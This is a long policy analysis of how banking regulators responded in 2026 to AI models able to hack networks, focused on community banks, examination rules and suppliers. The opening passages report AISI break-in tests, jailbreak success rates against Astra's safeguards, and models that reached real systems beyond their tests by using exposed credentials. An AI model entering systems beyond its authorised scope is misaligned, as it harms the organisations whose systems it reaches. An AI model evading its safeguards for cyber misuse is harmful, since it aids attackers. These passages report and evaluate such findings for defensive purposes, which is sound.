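AISI had also built a harder network, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. It took five months to build and secure, and it follows many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

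The result removes one of the doubts from April, since Zero Energy was not an easy target with a planted weakness, but others remain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in its set-up gave the model a head start. AISI also had OpenAI's safeguards switched off, while a criminal using the public version would have to get round them. In OpenAI's own tests before release, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through this layer of protection, though OpenAI also has separate monitoring to catch such requests.

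Britain's NCSC published its response the same day. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the leading models' progress as changing the "risk calculus for all organisations".

Safeguards of this kind do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In its first public comparison, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap had earlier been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up with April's Mythos Preview between August and November. Anthropic's forecast in May was a little slower, with Cheng and colleagues expecting models of that level to become widely available in six to twelve months.

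Attackers may not need the most advanced skills. Martin reported that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic methods, such as using exposed login details. A bank can prevent that with ordinary care, without waiting for a supplier's patch.

### The meeting at the Treasury

The April 7 meeting took place before most of this evidence existed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called it at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which broke the story two days later, they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

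The chief executives at the meeting included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase couldn't attend, but CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed that he was invited. JPMorgan was already one of the firms with access to the model.

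Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest banks, so the gathering seems a little less dramatic than the word "summoned" implies. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed senior government officials before the announcement.

Most public information about the meeting comes from anonymous sources. The Fed declined to comment and the Treasury didn't respond to reporters. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that the meeting had happened. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision, made so that defenders could repair important software first. Both accounts may be true, but the government has a larger role in Hassett's.

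Some of Bloomberg's sources said that Powell's participation in the meeting signalled concern about the whole financial system. The Trump administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, so a warning from Bessent alone might have looked like part of that dispute. The choice of banks also suggested a wider concern, since regulators class all of them as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the others.

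A cyberattack could do this because even the largest banks run the same few operating systems and rent computing from the same few cloud companies. Customers who can't reach their money at one bank may also worry about another. Regulators already make large banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks, which helps a bank pay for the damage but doesn't get the payment system running again.

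The bankers sounded calmer in public a week later, when they presented their quarterly results. American Banker reported that Solomon was "hyper-aware" of what the new models could do, and that Goldman Sachs was already using Mythos Preview for defence. Dimon said AI had made cyber risk worse and the model showed how many vulnerabilities still needed fixing. Pick told analysts "AI is our friend". The Treasury's technology staff were also trying to get access to the model, despite the Pentagon's label.

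No community bank appears in the accounts of the meeting. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs could try the model on their own systems, but a small bank depended on its software suppliers, or their suppliers, being among the few dozen organisations with access.

### Canada and Britain

On April 10, three days after the Washington meeting, the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group discussed Mythos. Its members include the central bank, the finance department and the six largest banks, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) and Karadeglija (2026). A Bank of Canada spokesman said only that the group had met to share information about cyber-related events.

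A week later, the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, said that financial systems had to "come to grips" with the risks, as CFJC Today reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026). He also said, correctly, that Mythos was not a one-off, and he added that nobody yet knew its full implications, according to The Canadian Press (2026). On April 29, Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, emailed executives at the firms it supervises. OSFI told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that it was focusing on how firms manage the technology's risks, not on the technology itself.

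In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and major banks by April 12, Reuters (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. According to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*, the group includes the chief executives of the eight largest British banks, along with insurers, officials and the firms that run payment and trading systems.

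On April 14 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in New York that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He wanted regulators to work out urgently how well it could find and exploit vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the resilience group met eight days later and announced that the industry was "prepared".

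It is hard to see how the group could have established this in a week. AISI, which had tested the model, had just said it didn't know how Mythos Preview would perform against well-defended systems, and the banks were partly judging themselves. A joint statement by the three British authorities was more useful because it gave firms practical guidance. According to the FCA, firms should be able to recover quickly from disruption and should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks.

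## April to September 2026: paused examinations and narrower guidance

By April 2026 the Fed had spent about a year narrowing what its examiners look for. Bowman told a roundtable on April 27 that supervisors were focusing on material financial risk and prioritizing "those matters that lead to a bank's failure". Under this approach, examiners concentrate on problems like bad loans or a shortage of cash and spend less time on an untidy policy manual. The other two federal banking agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, had proposed a similar change in October 2025, with a rule to focus their supervision and enforcement on practices likely to damage a bank's finances (OCC, 2026).

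The shift began before Mythos and wasn't a response to AI. The new approach is easiest to apply to risks that show up in a bank's accounts, such as bad loans. A security weakness usually costs a bank nothing until someone exploits it, so it was unclear how much attention examiners would still give to such weaknesses.

### The model risk guidance of April 17

Banks use quantitative models to predict which borrowers will default, to price loans and to flag suspicious payments. The checks a bank makes on these models are called model risk management. Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the three federal agencies replaced their guidance on model risk management. The Fed's version is known as SR 26-2, after the number of the letter that sent it to the Reserve Banks.

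The old guidance dated from 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC and the Fed wrote it together, the FDIC adopted it in 2017, and the agencies added a statement in 2021 on models used to detect money laundering. Bowman said that supervisors had gradually applied the guidance to things it was never meant to cover. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year.

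The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. According to the guidance, a careful bank writes down what a model is for, tests it, and has someone knowledgeable and independent look for faults in it. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may have to adjust it or build a new one. Checks should be more thorough for models the bank relies on more.

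A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is a weak reason, since banks may need guidance most when a technology is new. A better reason is that the checks suit models that output numbers. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones a year later, but it has no equally simple test for a chatbot's answers or for an agent whose many steps through the bank's systems change from day to day. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud, but not an AI agent that uses the score to decide whether to freeze an account.

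The exclusion changed little for most banks, because the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or do something unsafe or unsound.

The agencies told banks to rely on their own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for generative and agentic AI. Consumer protection laws, data security laws and the guidance on suppliers still apply. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the Treasury has also published a glossary of AI terms and an AI risk framework for financial firms, the first two of six planned resources.

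The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow. Its *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) also quoted the OCC's expectation that banks might use such AI more for "material financial decisions". Banks were therefore likely to use more AI that the existing guidance didn't cover while they waited for new guidance.

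The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, five weeks after the Denver speech, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The agency apparently now uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The framework has sections on cybersecurity, vendors and human control, and an example of how to sort AI uses into risk tiers.

SR 26-2 is about the AI that banks use. Neither it nor the old guidance dealt with attackers' AI, so the exclusion did not make banks easier to break into from outside. The exclusion matters more for leaks and accidents involving a bank's own AI tools.

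### Bowman's three steps

The April 27 roundtable was about cybersecurity. Its host was the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. The Fed published Bowman's remarks on May 1, after its interest-rate meeting. She named three steps for supervising new technology:

1. Regulators should keep up with new developments and coordinate across government. She gave the Treasury's April meeting with the largest banks as a good example.
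2. They should talk to banks regularly about the risks of new tools. Banks of all sizes had told them they were concerned about access to Mythos.
3. They should keep reviewing their own approach, with advice from banks, service providers and other experts.

All of these are tasks for regulators, and Bowman set no deadlines. She did not offer small banks a way to access Mythos or have someone else test their systems with it.

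She also asked how regulators' expectations about suppliers should apply to AI tools that banks buy, and which parts of model risk management should apply to AI. It was reasonable to leave these questions open three weeks after the Mythos announcement. But banks had to decide in the meantime whether to buy such tools, and the existing guidance on suppliers was, in her words, "vague in its scope and application".

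### A pause for the largest banks

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on May 20 that the Fed and the OCC were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). The OCC declined to comment and the Fed had no immediate comment. The article did not specify how many examinations were affected or when they would resume.

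According to these sources, regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while they and the banks tested the new models. Examiners kept working with the banks on cybersecurity, and the OCC was itself trying out Mythos. The sources said delaying examinations did not mean less oversight, but they were presumably regulators or bankers, and both groups had an interest in saying so.

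Still, the reason is plausible, because the people who gather documents for an examination and answer the examiners' questions are often those who would otherwise be fixing flaws. Jamie Dimon said JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" working on the problem full time. A delay is also less risky at a bank like JPMorgan, where federal examiners work all year round, than at a community bank. If examiners visit a small bank every 18 months and skip security once, three years could pass between security checks. Noonan and colleagues reported a pause only for the largest banks.

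Meanwhile, examiners were asking banks more about the banks' own AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that the Fed and the OCC now raised AI in every routine examination. Reuters based its report on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners asked what limits a bank had set on its AI systems, whether it could shut one down in an emergency, and who had the authority to do so. They also asked whether AI tools could reach data the tools had no permission to use. Banks had to explain how they would separate themselves from a supplier if an attacker compromised its system.

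The agencies treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices. But examiners were reportedly drawing on model risk principles, among others, two months after the agencies had excluded generative AI from their model risk guidance. Bankers could reasonably wonder whether their answers would later count against them. Bowman had made a similar complaint about digital assets in 2023.

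The questions were good, particularly those about access to data and leaving a supplier. A community bank could use them to check its own AI tools without waiting for an examiner.

### July: a lighter touch for low-risk AI

Bowman returned to banks' own use of AI in two July speeches. She gave the first, *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on July 7 at an online event of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities where she chairs the committee on supervision. The board had drafted a report on how financial firms can adopt AI responsibly. Campbell reported that Bowman wanted regulators to treat low-risk uses of AI more lightly.

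She also wanted them to consider a bank's size. What suits a large bank with complicated AI "is not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses", she said, as quoted in ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026).

A week later, she told a Fed conference on financial inclusion that each bank should decide when and how to innovate. Bowman (2026) said in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* that regulators should set clear expectations and "not micromanage individual business decisions". She thought AI might help banks lend to people with little credit history, but acknowledged that using it in credit decisions raised harder legal questions than other uses did.

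This approach sorts AI by the decision it affects, which works well for lending but less well for security. An AI tool that only summarises documents seems low-risk because it makes no decisions, but if it can read every customer file, a leak from it could be as bad as one from a lending system. Bowman did say that banks should add controls for each tool's specific risks, but the July 14 speech did not mention cyberattacks.

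### When a security weakness counts as a financial risk

On August 27, the OCC and the FDIC adopted the rule they had proposed in October 2025. The proposal had drawn about 36 comments, according to Banking Dive. The rule took effect on November 2, so it was final but not yet in force when Bowman spoke to the bankers in Denver.

It sets out when the two agencies may criticise a bank and what the bank then has to do. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) described four categories:

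| Category | When examiners can use it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | The bank departs from accepted standards of prudence, and this has materially harmed its finances, or is likely to harm them or the deposit insurance fund | Face possible formal enforcement |
| Matter requiring attention | The practice could reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or the bank has broken a law or regulation | Fix the problem |
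| Other violation | The bank has broken a banking law, but the agency takes neither of the steps above | Correct it if the agency requires this |
| Supervisory observation | Examiners see a weakness that is less serious than a matter requiring attention | Nothing; it need not even tell its board |

Examiners can therefore issue a matter requiring attention before a security weakness causes a loss, if the weakness "could reasonably be expected to, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions," do material financial harm. Financial harm means losses or other damage to things like the bank's capital, earnings or access to cash. Examiners need objective facts and sound reasoning to show that such harm could reasonably be expected.

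Suppose the $400 million bank has not patched its remote-access device for six weeks, criminals are using the same flaw against other banks, and its backups are on the same network as everything else. An examiner could make a good case that ransomware might close the bank for days. But if the bank has $40 million in capital and earns $4 million a year, an attack that costs $2 million would equal half a year's profit and only 5% of its capital. Examiners could disagree about whether that harm is "material", and PwC expects the term's meaning to depend on their judgment.

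More ordinary weaknesses are harder to fit into the rule. For example, a bank may install patches slowly when nobody is known to be exploiting the unpatched flaws, or it may never have rehearsed its plan for responding to an attack. These look like problems of process, and the OCC and the FDIC said that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The examiner may record only an observation, which the bank is free to ignore, even though a bank reduces its patch gap mostly by improving its process.

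AI makes it easier to argue that such a weakness is material. After Mythos, an examiner can point to published tests in which a model turned known flaws into working exploits within hours, so an attack on a bank that takes weeks to patch is more foreseeable than it was in 2025. But AI also leaves examiners less time to act. If an examiner waits for evidence that criminals are using a particular flaw, the criminals may attack the bank before the examiner issues a finding.

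Small banks may face less pressure under the rule than large ones. The agencies set a lower threshold of harm for institutions that pose more risk, taking into account their size and complexity, which implies a higher threshold for a small, simple bank. The theft of customers' records may also not count as financial harm if the bank itself loses little, although examiners could still act if the bank had broken a law.

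The OCC also proposed to narrow that second route in a separate proposal published the same day, which would reserve matters requiring attention for "substantive" violations of law. Failing to follow the OCC's safety and soundness guidelines would not by itself count as a violation, though the OCC could still enforce them through a separate process. This could affect cybersecurity because the agencies' standards for protecting customer information are guidelines.

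The August rule does not bind the Fed. PwC noted that the Fed had a similar focus on material financial risk but no formal rule on it, and still used its own thresholds for findings. State supervisors can also keep their own standards. According to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices*, the rule does not change the standards of prudent risk management or examiners' discretion over a bank's ratings. An examiner who can't justify a formal finding about weak security might still give the bank a lower rating.

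The OCC also changed its manuals to limit how much work a finding can create. Each matter requiring attention must now deal with one concern, and examiners must rely substantially on a bank's internal auditors if those auditors have a satisfactory rating. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that examiners also have less freedom to order "lookbacks", in which a bank searches its past records for problems. Ordering fewer lookbacks saves money, but after a break-in, a lookback can help a bank find out how long the attacker was inside.

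### September: longer gaps and proposals about suppliers

Two weeks later, on September 10, the agencies extended the 18-month examination cycle to healthy banks with $3 billion to $6 billion in assets. The $400 million bank was already eligible for that cycle.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in 12 months and fourteenfold in 18. The comparison is rough, and agencies can examine a bank early if they are worried about it. But when examiners approve a bank's defences under the longer, 18-month cycle, their judgment has to hold up against much stronger attackers by the next visit.

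On September 11 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third-party risk to replace the 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) described it as less detailed and more deferential to a bank's own judgment. A bank would concentrate on "higher-risk" suppliers. A supplier falls into this group if its disruption could cause a significant breach of the law, or if disruption is materially likely and could materially harm the bank's finances. The bank would remain responsible for what suppliers do on its behalf.

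The 2023 guidance expects banks to keep a list of all their suppliers. Under the proposal, a bank could decide not to keep extensive lists of suppliers that pose little risk, such as those providing office support or physical security. This would save work, but it may leave out suppliers that an attacker would find useful. In 2013, hackers got into the network of the American retailer Target with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target could have managed without the contractor for a week, so a test based on disruption might have missed the danger. A bank should also ask which suppliers can log in to its network.

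Under the proposal, small banks could share the work of checking suppliers by joining a consortium, or rely on assessments by outside consultants. That makes sense when hundreds of banks use the same core provider and each would otherwise ask it the same questions.

The agencies paired the proposal with a statement on how community banks deal with core providers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that, according to regulators, these providers sometimes give banks little information and can obstruct their checks. The regulators planned to supervise the providers more closely, against the general trend towards lighter supervision. This may help small banks more than anything else the agencies did in these months, because a bank with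 three IT people can't force a large software company to answer its questions.

None of this was final by early December. The agencies extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, and the Fed did the same for a separate guide for the community banks it supervises, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until the agencies finish.

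State supervisors were more specific about AI. Pape reported that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its questions on September 16 with a list of documents examiners might request and a set of risk tiers. The tiers let examiners spend less time on a tool that drafts marketing emails and more on one that approves loans or moves money. Since state agencies supervise most US banks, this optional material may reach more community banks than SR 26-2.

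### The dispute over lighter supervision

In American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, Thomas Kingsley argued that the August rule's tying of criticism to material risk should reduce overreach by examiners and make their treatment of banks more consistent. He argued that it should also save banks the cost of responding to findings that are not formally binding but carry a lot of weight. He added that the rule's success would depend on how the agencies put it into practice.

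The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 gives this argument some support. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, but examiners had not forced it to deal with the interest-rate losses and unstable deposits that destroyed it. A long list of findings can distract everyone from the most important one. At a small bank, writing up the patching policy can also take staff away from installing patches.

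Bowman's own argument is more about innovation. She thinks banks know their customers and their risk appetite better than regulators do, and that detailed requirements could keep useful technology away from small banks. This is persuasive for a chatbot or a lending tool, where the bank bears much of the loss from a mistake, but less so for security, because a break-in can also hurt the bank's customers and the other banks it is connected to.

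In October, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked federal regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. State attorneys general had already written to Congress about AI's threat to the financial system. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

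Other critics focused on SR 26-2. In May, RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objected that the agencies had left out generative and agentic AI just as banks were building AI into lending and trading, and had given no timeline for covering them. The criticism of the missing timeline is fair, but the commentary called SR 26-2 a "rulebook" when it is non-binding guidance, and putting AI back into it would only have added more such guidance.

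Some commentators argued that banks and examiners could manage without new rules. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Chris Stanley (2026) accepted that generative and agentic AI might be changing too fast for definitive guidance, but argued that banks still had to deal with the risks.

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that recent federal guidance had not set rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already had tools for checking that it was safe. Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who led the Philadelphia Fed until 2025, wrote the piece four days before Bowman's Denver speech. He was most likely referring to SR 26-2, which asks each bank to choose its own controls for generative and agentic AI. An examiner could still ask whether an AI agent gets the testing, independent challenge and monitoring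 that the guidance describes for other models.

Harker's approach depends on examiners being able to press a bank that gives poor answers, and the August rule makes that harder at banks the OCC and the FDIC supervise. PwC, which advises banks and did not oppose the rule, expected it to lock in an already sharp fall in new matters requiring attention. PwC also warned that problems might become "less visible or urgent" to managers and boards.

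On cybersecurity, the critics have the better argument. Examiners can still act before a loss, so Warren's "obstruct" is a bit strong. But they now have to show that a weakness could plausibly cause serious financial damage, and in security the best evidence of that is often the attack itself. Outsiders will struggle to find out whether examiners let such weaknesses pass, because findings about individual banks are confidential. The agencies could remove much of the doubt by publishing a short list of security failings that they will normally treat as material, such as backups that an intruder could delete or administrator accounts that need only a password.

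## September 29, 2026: what Bowman told the community banks

The Community Bank Cyber Workshop took place on September 29 and 30 at the Denver branch of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The Reserve Banks of Chicago, Minneapolis, St. Louis and San Francisco co-hosted it, according to the Chicago bank.

Bowman recorded her remarks to the bankers in advance (Newsroom America, 2026), so nobody in the room could ask her to explain them.

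### What she said

The most detailed press account is Bao's Chinese-language report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储鲍曼：AI对银行业机遇与风险并存，美联储敦促加强系统安全防护*. Bao reports that Bowman described AI as both a tool for defence and a risk that keeps changing, and that she thought it had great potential for attackers and defenders alike.

She had said much the same about Mythos in remarks that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on May 1, but in September she spoke about AI in general rather than one model's ability to find flaws. The three steps she named in May were all for regulators, while most of the tasks she named in Denver were for the banks.

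She said that a bank's defence starts with four basic measures:

- keeping an up-to-date inventory of its assets, such as its computers and programs
- using phishing-resistant authentication, a login check that a fake website can't pass on
- tightening control over who can log in and what each person can reach
- having a sound procedure for finding vulnerabilities and installing patches.

None of these needs AI, and most of the list would have been good advice ten years ago. It is still a sensible place to start, because the AI models that accidentally got into real systems during tests over the summer mostly used basic methods such as exposed login details.

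The list differs a little from her 2023 advice, which strongly emphasised training staff to recognise phishing. Bao's account of the four measures includes a stronger login check but doesn't mention training. Putting the login check ahead of training is probably right, since AI can now write a flawless email and the check still works after an employee has fallen for one.

Bowman also wanted boards and senior managers to take an active part. A small bank's directors may be a farmer, a lawyer and a car dealer, none of whom can judge whether a server is secure. But they can ask how long the bank takes to install an urgent patch, and decide whether to pay for a fourth IT employee or close online banking for an evening while staff install a patch.

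She then acknowledged that all this preparation can be a heavy burden for community banks. She said this is why the Fed keeps adjusting its examinations of banks' computer systems to reflect each bank's risk and new threats.

### What she promised and what she left open

Bowman's remark about examinations was the only promise in the press accounts, and a modest one, since she was describing something the Fed was already doing. It could mean lighter or heavier examinations for a small bank. A lender with simple systems might get fewer questions if examiners go by the bank's risk, but more questions, for example about the device its employees use to connect from home, if they go by new threats. Bowman probably meant mainly lighter examinations, since she brought them up while talking about the burden on small banks. Campbell also wrote in a summary for American Banker that Bowman wanted oversight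 to fit a bank's size and complexity.

Size is a poor guide to how likely a bank is to be attacked. Dana Turner, head of security at Union Bank and Trust in Nebraska, believes that attackers care more about how exposed an institution is than how big it is, according to *Small Firms, Same Targets* from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share information about threats. A $400 million bank with an unpatched remote-access device is an easier target than a $40 billion bank without one, and an attacker using AI to search the internet for such devices will find a small bank's as quickly as a large bank's.

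There is still a good case for tailoring. A small bank's failure does less damage to the financial system, and an examination that takes two weeks of one employee's time is a far heavier burden on a three-person department than on JPMorgan. Examiners could reconcile these points by using size to decide how much paperwork to demand, and exposure to decide which weaknesses a bank must fix. The accounts of the speech don't suggest that Bowman drew this distinction.

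None of the reporters mentioned a deadline, money for small banks or a new rule. Any of these would have been bigger news than a list of basic measures, so Bowman probably announced none of them.

But she could have been more specific without spending money or issuing a rule. She could have told bankers which parts of the examination would change and when, or suggested how many days a bank should take to patch a flaw that criminals are already using. That number wouldn't be binding, but a director could compare the bank's own figure with it, which isn't possible with a phrase like "sound procedures".

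The press accounts also contain nothing about software suppliers, though Bowman had talked about them at the workshops in 2023 and 2024. The reporters may have left that part out. The Fed had also joined a proposal on suppliers less than three weeks earlier, so the bankers could look there for its position.

### Warning or reassurance?

Reporters differed on the main point. American Banker led with the threat and what boards and managers should do about it. PYMNTS called AI a "Blessing and Threat" in its headline, but its first sentence put the danger before the benefits. Bao's headline paired opportunity with risk and added that the Fed was urging banks to strengthen their protection.

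The balanced version accurately reflects what Bowman said about AI. The version with the warning better conveys what she wanted from her audience, because everything she reportedly asked for was protection against attacks. Nobody reported her asking the bankers to buy or try an AI tool. A banker who read only the PYMNTS headline might have expected advice about adopting AI, and would have missed the protective steps she asked banks to take.

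For context, Bao also mentioned Bowman's earlier view that the Fed shouldn't micromanage banks on AI, and Bloomberg's report that regulators had paused some cyber examinations. He seems right to take her remarks on examinations as a sign that the Fed would vary its requirements according to banks' size and risk. He also argues that traditional, passive defences can no longer keep up with attackers who use AI. This appears to be his own comment, and it is more alarming than anything he attributes to Bowman.

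### The banks in her audience

Community banks hold about 11% of US banking assets, but they make 37% of small loans to businesses and 63% of agricultural loans. Milhorn (2025) gave these figures in *Preserving America's Community Banks* as head of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). An attack that closed one of these banks for a week would have little national effect, but in a farming county at planting time it could leave many people without credit or access to their accounts.

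Turner says that small institutions face the same threats as large ones with far fewer resources, and most of the people in Denver are probably in the same situation. His bank still takes part in multinational exercises with 14 infrastructure industries and keeps an inventory of "every person, place, and thing in the bank". Being small helps with the inventory, because a bank with six branches can count its machines in a few days, while a global bank may never finish.

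But Union Bank and Trust has billions of dollars in assets and can afford a head of security. At the hypothetical $400 million bank, the person who would keep the inventory also resets passwords and fixes the printers. Turner's example shows that a community bank can meet a high standard, but it's weak evidence that a typical one can.

Small banks can get some help for free. *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (Dortch, 2026) reports that more than 400 bankers took part in an exercise run by the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the main trade association for small banks, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The US has roughly 4,000 community banks, so even if every participant came from a different bank, about nine in ten banks did not take part.

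ICBA's *Cyber and Data Security* describes another series of exercises, run with the Treasury, in which bankers work through a ransomware attack, an incident at an outside firm and an attack that uses AI. ICBA wants technical staff and senior leaders to attend as a team. Attending one would be a reasonable way for a bank president to take an "active part" in cybersecurity.

### A few suppliers for thousands of banks

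CSBS's survey analysis *Adapting to the Digital Age* found that about 82% of banks relied only on an outside firm for core processing, 12% did it only in-house, and 5% did both.

Most banks that outsource this work use the same few firms. Yacik's *Upstarts Covet Your Core* named FIS, Fiserv, Jack Henry and Finastra, and reported that many people in the industry put their combined share well over 90%. The article is several years old and the figure is an industry impression, so the exact share may be wrong. Yacik also described banks' complaints about high fees, outdated systems and the cost of breaking a contract.

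A flaw in a popular core system could expose hundreds of banks at once, but the provider can also protect them all with a single repair. A large provider almost certainly has a better security team than a bank with three IT people. If every community bank took its core system back in-house, most would probably be less safe.

The banks' weak position with their suppliers is a bigger problem than outsourcing itself. In December 2025, the OCC issued a request for information asking whether relationships with core processors and other essential suppliers were limiting community banks' ability to compete. PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes* described the replies as "a joint diagnosis of structural friction", because banks and financial technology firms had much the same complaints, including the difficulty of connecting other products to a core system and getting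 data out of it.

Most of this evidence is about price, contracts and convenience. The CSBS analysis measured banks' satisfaction with their core processing on criteria including cost, speed of innovation, customer service and compatibility with other suppliers, but security wasn't among those listed. Bankers' frustration with their suppliers is therefore well documented, but it gives little indication of whether those suppliers are easy to break into.

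Late warnings are a clearer security problem. Dortch, writing for ICBA, pointed out that if a supplier doesn't tell a bank quickly about a weakness, the bank may not have time to protect its own network. The 2021 incident-reporting rule helps only in part, because it covers disruptions to a supplier's services. A supplier that finds a dangerous flaw in its software before anyone has exploited it has no disruption to report, and a thief who quietly copies customer data may not cause one. In such cases the bank mostly depends on its contract with the supplier.

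### The complaint about access to the strongest models

On April 15, eight days after the Mythos announcement, ICBA reported that it had approached members of Project Glasswing on behalf of community banks, which had no direct access to Mythos. It had also set up an AI task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states.

A month later, ICBA joined associations from energy, healthcare, technology and other industries in asking the administration for coordinated action. In ICBA's *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk* (2026), the groups argued that the government should work with AI companies on the problem because an attack on one industry can spread to others.

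President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that promised small banks much of what they had asked for. It directed federal agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals, local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced AI models. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

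Trump's AI order instructed agencies to promote access but did not itself give any bank access, so American Banker's headline, *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, was an overstatement. ICBA was more careful, saying it hoped the order would result in "equitable access" to federal help with AI security. AI companies' participation was voluntary, which one technology executive dismissed as "theater". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics preferred a voluntary system, but worried that the order's process for reviewing new models before release could delay the tools that defenders need.

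It is less clear how a $400 million bank would use Mythos. The model works best when it can read a program's source code, and the bank doesn't have the code for its core system. Testing its own network for old software, weak passwords and insecure settings would be useful, but a cheaper model can find many of those. If Mythos found 300 weaknesses, the bank's main problem would be finding time for its three IT people to fix them.

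Small banks gain more when their suppliers have the strongest models, provided the suppliers pass on fixes quickly. ICBA's approach to the members of Glasswing therefore made sense, and the clearinghouse could matter more to a small bank than its own access. The complaint about fairness still has some force, because large banks had a head start in repairing their systems and criminals tend to move on to banks that are still vulnerable.

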